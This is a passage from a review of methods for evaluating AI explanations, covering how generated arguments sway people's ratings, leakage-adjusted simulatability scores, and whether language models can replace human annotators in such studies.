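None of these studies shows how much a written explanation can change people's opinion of the answer itself. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against both the correct answer and a wrong answer.

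One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o generated an argument for this answer, that a bedroom is quiet and private, and an argument against it, that people often share bedrooms.

People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against and five with both, which gave 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with ratings from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments.

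| Change in mean rating | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct answer | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social situations, wrong answer | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General knowledge, correct answer | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| General knowledge, wrong answer | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments against correct answers lowered the ratings of those answers by more than a point, on questions people could easily have judged for themselves. Arguments in favour of wrong answers raised their ratings by nearly half a point.

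Correct answers scored slightly lower when shown with arguments in favour. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may infer that it is *only* plausible. Alternatively, the new raters may have used the top of the scale less than those in the earlier study. Comparing the new ratings with one another avoids this problem. Answers shown with an argument in favour scored between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher than the same answers shown with an argument against. Longer arguments didn't have a noticeably larger effect.

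People rated the answers, not the arguments, so these figures don't measure how good they thought the explanations were. But the figures do suggest a problem for studies that ask people to rate explanations. GPT-4o wrote each argument on request, so none explained a decision it had made, yet the arguments still changed people's opinions. If reading an explanation makes an answer seem more likely, raters may then rate the explanation higher because it supports an answer that seems sensible.

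### What applies to highlighted words

People can also be more confident than accurate when they see highlights. Annotators were confident in wrong answers about A2R+P's labels, and students who saw LIME's highlights expected them to help with predictions, but their predictions got worse. Highlights can also sway opinion, as in the income experiment, though there is less evidence for this. No study here has followed Palta and colleagues by highlighting the evidence for an answer for some people and the evidence against it for others.

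Simulation precision is hard to apply to highlighted words. A sentence can state a rule that covers new cases, such as that people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but a highlight on "cynical" gives readers no definite way to predict the model's output for a review that doesn't contain the word. Chen and colleagues' rules would therefore exclude most follow-ups, and precision would depend on the few that were left.

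*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also by Hong and Roth, comes closest to a direct comparison, although the guesser was a language model, not a person. They put the parts of a Wikipedia passage that had most influenced a model's answer into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The guesser then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the guesser's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word changed it by about one point at most. When another language model rewrote the selected evidence more fluently, the gain was only about two points, so fluent wording doesn't seem to make up for missing information.

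The model's own chain of thought helped most, with gains of 18 to 24 points, but much of the gain was not specific to the model. Reasoning written by Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24 points when the guesser predicted Llama 3 and by 18 points on average when it predicted other models. The reasoning must mostly have helped the guesser work out what the passage implied, which is the task-solving shortcut again. Highlights can also help in this way by pointing a reader to the relevant passage, but a chain of thought can supply most of the reasoning.

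Plausibility also means something different for written explanations than for highlighted words. A rater can mark down a written explanation because it gets a date wrong or contradicts itself. A highlight can be wrong only about the word's influence on the model, which raters can't check by reading.

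## Replacing human annotators with models

Tests on people are too slow for the number of comparisons researchers want to make. When Hase and colleagues checked their automatic measure by hand, three of them gave 1,800 answers and still covered less than 1 per cent of the data. In *ConSim*, a language model made the guesses for 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and other settings, for about seven dollars. Chen, Johnson and colleagues write in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) that experiments on people usually compare only a few explanation methods, which researchers often choose for their popularity.

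A model can be a useful stand-in for human annotators if the explanations that help it most also help people most, even if it doesn't think like a person. Several of the studies below used five people or fewer to check this.

### A score that allows for leakage

Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, to guess another model's answers. They trained it on that model's answers, sometimes hiding the question and sometimes the explanation so that it learned to use both. T5 then guessed each answer three times, from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone.

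An explanation counts as leaking if the guesser is right from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is calculated as follows, where "correct" is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one:

gain on one example = correct with question and explanation − correct with question alone

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking examples + average gain on non-leaking examples)

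Here is an invented case with 100 explanations:

| | Leaking | Non-leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Correct with question alone | 60 | 12 |
| Correct with question and explanation | 80 | 9 |
| Average gain | +25 points | −15 points |

Overall, the explanations raised the guesser's accuracy from 72 to 89 per cent, a gain of 17 points. LAS is only 5 points because the 20 explanations that didn't leak lowered the guesser's accuracy, and LAS gives those 20 as much total weight as the other 80.

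The adjustment can change which explanations look best. In one comparison on commonsense questions, the guesser correctly predicted a system's answers 92.3 per cent of the time when given the system's explanations, and people's answers 90.1 per cent of the time when given people's explanations. But LAS was −1.3 for the system's explanations and 14.7 for the people's.

LAS doesn't remove leakage entirely. If the guesser can find the answer from the explanation alone, it will nearly always find it when it also sees the question. The gain on leaking examples therefore depends mostly on how often the question alone wasn't enough, and an explanation that gives away the answer to a hard question still gets full credit. The score is also unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97 of 100 leak, the other three determine half of the score.

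To compare T5 with people, three of the researchers did the guessing themselves for 600 examples. Whether an explanation leaked to them and whether it leaked to T5 had a rank correlation of 0.53, but the correlation for the gain on each example was only 0.29. According to the paper's counts, the two gains were identical for 351 of the 600 examples (58.5 per cent), compared with about 49 per cent expected by chance. Only 50 of the 159 explanations that helped T5 also helped the person, and only 23 of the 85 that misled T5 also misled the person.

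Even if the correlation is weak on single examples, averages over thousands of examples could still rank systems correctly, because random differences would cancel out. But some differences were systematic. T5 was better at predicting models and the researchers were better at predicting people, by about 13 percentage points on average. If a model's explanations help the guesser more than they help people, the guesser's results will tend to overstate the benefit to people.

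Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings had little to do with LAS. The best predictor was whether the guesser could recover the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that leaked the answer in this way averaged 2.58 on the commonsense questions, against 2.44 for the others, and 3.21 against 3.02 on the task of judging how two sentences are logically related. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that raters like an explanation that points clearly to the answer, whether or not it adds anything.

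### When the target is the true label

Wiegreffe and colleagues justify their automatic measure partly by citing the LAS experiments, which they say show a moderate to high correlation with human scores from both experts and crowdworkers. This overstates the correlation for crowdworkers, because their ratings mainly followed leakage.

Their measure can also penalise an explanation for the model's mistakes, because its target is the true label. On one set of commonsense questions, human-written explanations raised the guesser's accuracy by 21.3 points, while those from a T5 model that produced its answer and explanation together lowered it by 6.2 points. That model answered only about 65 per cent of the questions correctly. When it was wrong, a clear explanation of its answer would have led the guesser away from the true label, but would have scored well if the target had been the model's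 own answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either bad explanations or bad answers. To check the measure, one of them scored 120 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5 per cent of the time. This suggests the guesser does roughly what a person would with the same target.

### Models can use information that people miss

Chen, Johnson and colleagues call their method SimEvals. They train a machine-learning model, the agent, on the information a participant in an experiment would see, and have it answer the same questions. If the agent does much better with one kind of explanation than another, researchers have a reason to test the better kind on people.

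They compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict the output of an income model, with human results taken from Hase and Bansal. The second was to say whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The third was to detect whether a model's training data contained an error that replaced some high earners' ages with the average age. For the second and third tasks, they recruited 20 crowdworkers for each kind of explanation. In the table, the agents' figures are for the largest amount of data tested, and GAM is a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves serve as the explanation.

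| Task | Explanation | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
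| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Only the large differences between explanations carry over from agents to people. For both, LIME is clearly the best on the second task, and SHAP and GAM are clearly the best on the third. SHAP helped the agents slightly on the second task, but people who saw it did worse than those who saw no explanation, though not significantly. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against interpreting small gaps, and present SimEvals as a way to plan human studies, not replace them.

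The first task is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent saw the explanation of the input whose output it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal's participants never did. LIME's weights add up to an approximation of the model's output, as with the excerpt about teenage boys, so an agent only has to learn to add them. The agent's perfect score with LIME is probably due to label leakage. The people and the agent rank LIME, Anchor and no explanation in the same order, but two unrelated rankings of three items would match one time in six.

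The agents were also far more accurate than people throughout. Even with LIME on the second task, where the agents were almost always right, the crowdworkers' accuracy varied widely because only some of them worked out how to use the scores. An agent's accuracy is therefore closer to a measure of how much information an explanation contains than of how much a person will use. An agent could also learn the kind of code Jacovi and Goldberg worried about, in which the positions of the highlights reveal the label, and a person would probably never notice it.

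Measured leakage differs depending on whether people or models guess the answer from the explanation. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, showed people only the written explanation and the five possible answers to a commonsense question. The majority picked the correct answer for 43 per cent of the explanations in one dataset, CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 model to do this task on the same version of CoS-E, and it was right 69 per cent of the time.

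Part of the gap arises because people could answer "cannot tell" and the model could not. But even if people had guessed at random for every explanation they got wrong or left unanswered, they would have reached only about 54 per cent. The model had also trained on thousands of these explanations, so it may have learned habits of the crowdworkers who wrote them, such as beginning with the correct answer. A measure that uses such a model to decide which explanations leak will find leaks that people would not.

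### What the best explanation should score

LAS discounts explanations that give away the answer. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) instead requires that an "explanation" consisting only of the model's predicted label get the highest score of all. Nobody knows what score an ordinary explanation deserves, but the label is certainly consistent with itself, so it can be used to check the measure.

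They also require that a rewording change the score if and only if it changes the explanation's meaning, and that the score for the bare label not depend on the model's accuracy.

Guessers pretrained on large amounts of other text did badly on the first and third requirements. On the task about pairs of sentences, giving a pretrained guesser the model's label raised its accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 55 for a guesser trained from scratch. The pretrained guesser could presumably predict most of the labels from the sentences alone, so it had little to gain. Its gain also differed by 33 points between examples the model got right and examples the model got wrong, compared with about 2 points for the guesser trained from scratch. On two of the three datasets, though, training from scratch made the score less sensitive to changes of meaning than the best alternative did.

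Chan and colleagues tested the first requirement with five people and 50 commonsense questions. People can't forget what they know, so they imitated a guesser without prior knowledge by shifting every letter one place along the alphabet, which turns "hello" into "ifmmp". Seeing the model's label raised accuracy by 72 points with the coded text and by 52 points with ordinary English. Without an explanation, people's confidence was 1.13 out of 4 with the coded text and 2.94 with English.

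This supports the claim that prior knowledge leaves less room for a gain, for both people and models, but it doesn't show that people and automatic guessers agree on which explanations are better. A person can do little with a coded explanation except look for a string of letters that matches one of the answers.

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should move beyond this kind of score, because an explanation that only states the model's label gets the maximum score but conveys almost nothing about how the model reached that label.

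### A stand-in for raters

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to measure how much an explanation helps a model predict the answer, apart from any help that comes from leaking it. They train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and identify the words it relies on. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. They then train a guesser on all the versions and penalise it for relying on anything that differs between them. The RORA score is how much the explanation increases the guesser's log-probability for the answer, compared with a guesser that sees only the question.

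The words that reveal the answer in a written explanation are often part of the reasoning, so deleting them, although easier, would often remove some of the reasoning too.

The table gives results for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, with human ratings of explanations language models wrote. "Accuracy gain" is the measure Wiegreffe and colleagues use. The scales differ, so only the order within each column matters.

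| Explanation | RORA | LAS | Accuracy gain | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.138 | – |
| Question and answer combined into a statement | 0.043 | 0.131 | 0.376 | – |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | undefined | 0.406 | – |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.283 | 0.161 | 0.316 | 2.69 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.311 | 2.32 |
| Written by Llama 2 7B | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.121 | 1.16 |
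| Written by Flan-T5 Large | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.39 |

RORA handles leakage much better than LAS and accuracy gain do. It scores the facts well above an empty restatement, while the other two score the restatement higher. LAS can't score the bare answer because every such explanation leaks, which leaves no non-leaking group to average. Adding the answer to the end of the facts barely changes RORA (0.115 to 0.119) but nearly triples the accuracy gain (0.138 to 0.406).

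The agreement with human ratings is less impressive. RORA ranks the four language models in the same order as people do, but so does the plain accuracy gain, which rewards leakage. LAS only swaps GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The four models differ so much in ability that almost any sensible measure would get most of the order right, so this comparison can't show that correcting for leakage brings a score closer to human opinion. The correction might even move scores further from human opinion, since Hase and colleagues' raters slightly preferred explanations that leaked.

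RORA also measures how well an explanation supports the dataset's answer, not the answer a particular model gave. It could replace a person judging whether an explanation adds useful information about the question, but not one judging whether three highlighted words fit a classifier's mistaken label.

### Language models that solve the task themselves

Newer studies prompt a general-purpose language model to take the test instead of training a model for it. In *ConSim*, GPT-4o-mini reads 20 texts with a classifier's labels and predicts the labels it gave 20 others. The classifier mislabeled half of the 40 texts. The explanations describe "concepts", which are patterns in the classifier's internal activity. The prompt lists the words that activate each concept most. The explanations accompany only the first 20 texts or describe the classifier as a whole, so they don't directly reveal the labels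 being tested.

*ConSim* relies on an earlier study by De Bona and colleagues for evidence that language models can replace people here. That study found high correlations with human performance. The researchers describe the results as an approximation that can help decide which human studies are worth paying for.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, repeats these experiments with four other language models and adds word importance scores and written explanations. In a control condition, the guessers saw only the task description and the class names, without any explanations or classifier labels, and still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

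Half of the test items are classifier errors, so a guesser that always gives the true label scores exactly 0.5. To reach 0.7, the guessers must also have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40 per cent of its errors (0.2/0.5), without having seen any of its behaviour. They were probably solving the task and getting the same ambiguous texts wrong, or disagreeing with the same doubtful true labels, which the shortcut formula doesn't account for.

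On long film reviews, where the sentiment is easier to identify, the guessers gave the true label more than 90 per cent of the time from the class names alone. Their agreement with the classifier was therefore close to 50 per cent, and explanations didn't change this. Telling the guessers to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally made scores slightly worse.

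For three of the four guessers, concept explanations raised scores by only one to three points. The fourth, Llama 3.1, did worse with almost every kind of explanation. Explanations of very different quality could also produce the same score. One method explained how a classifier recognised dentists by listing "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against that label. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

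The result for word importance scores is the most relevant to highlighted text. The researchers used one of the guessers to compare ten methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. LIME scored highest, but by at most 0.004, and none of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was statistically significant. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, students' predictions were about ten points worse after they saw LIME explanations of other passages. Replacing the students with a guesser whose answers barely change with the explanations could not have revealed that drop.

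*ConSim* tries to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the guesser has to learn what each class means. But explanations can then score well by revealing the names. The "explanation" that only names the predicted class had almost no effect (0.002) when the real names were visible. When they were hidden, it raised scores by 0.138 over no explanation and beat the best real method by 0.022. Replacing class names inside the explanations wouldn't solve this, because a word like "teeth" identifies the class just as well.

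These results don't rule out replacing human annotators with language models. All four guessers had fewer than 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so much stronger models might make better use of the explanations. The gains may also have been small because the explanations contained little that the guessers could use. The clearest gains came on a task where the classes, such as anger and annoyance, were easy to confuse and the guessers had more to learn.

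### Explanations that help models more than people

Other studies from 2026 are more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues found that a language model's explanations of its own answers help models predict its behaviour. In their June comparison, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth found that chains of thought helped a great deal, but naming the most influential word hardly helped.

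These results are compatible with the small gains in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, because the tests differ. Hong and Roth asked two questions about the same passage, so reasoning from the first could carry over to the second. In the other study, the guessers had to generalise from 20 explained texts to unrelated ones. The written explanations they saw also came from a separate language model, which had no special access to the reasons for the classifier's predictions.

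These results don't show that people would gain as much. In Hong and Roth's other paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, both people and language models tried to predict GPT-4's answers. Agreement between the two was only about 0.60. Explanations raised people's accuracy by two points and the model judges' accuracy by much more.

One possible reason is that a language model takes every sentence of an explanation into account, while a person may rely on one convincing detail. Another is that the judges were trained on similar text to GPT-4 and answer in similar ways, so they draw the same conclusions from its explanations as it would. Either would make the judges good at predicting a model but a poor guide to how well a person could. The judges' gain is the relevant figure for a company that wants one model to monitor another, but it could greatly overstate how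 much highlights or explanations help human readers.
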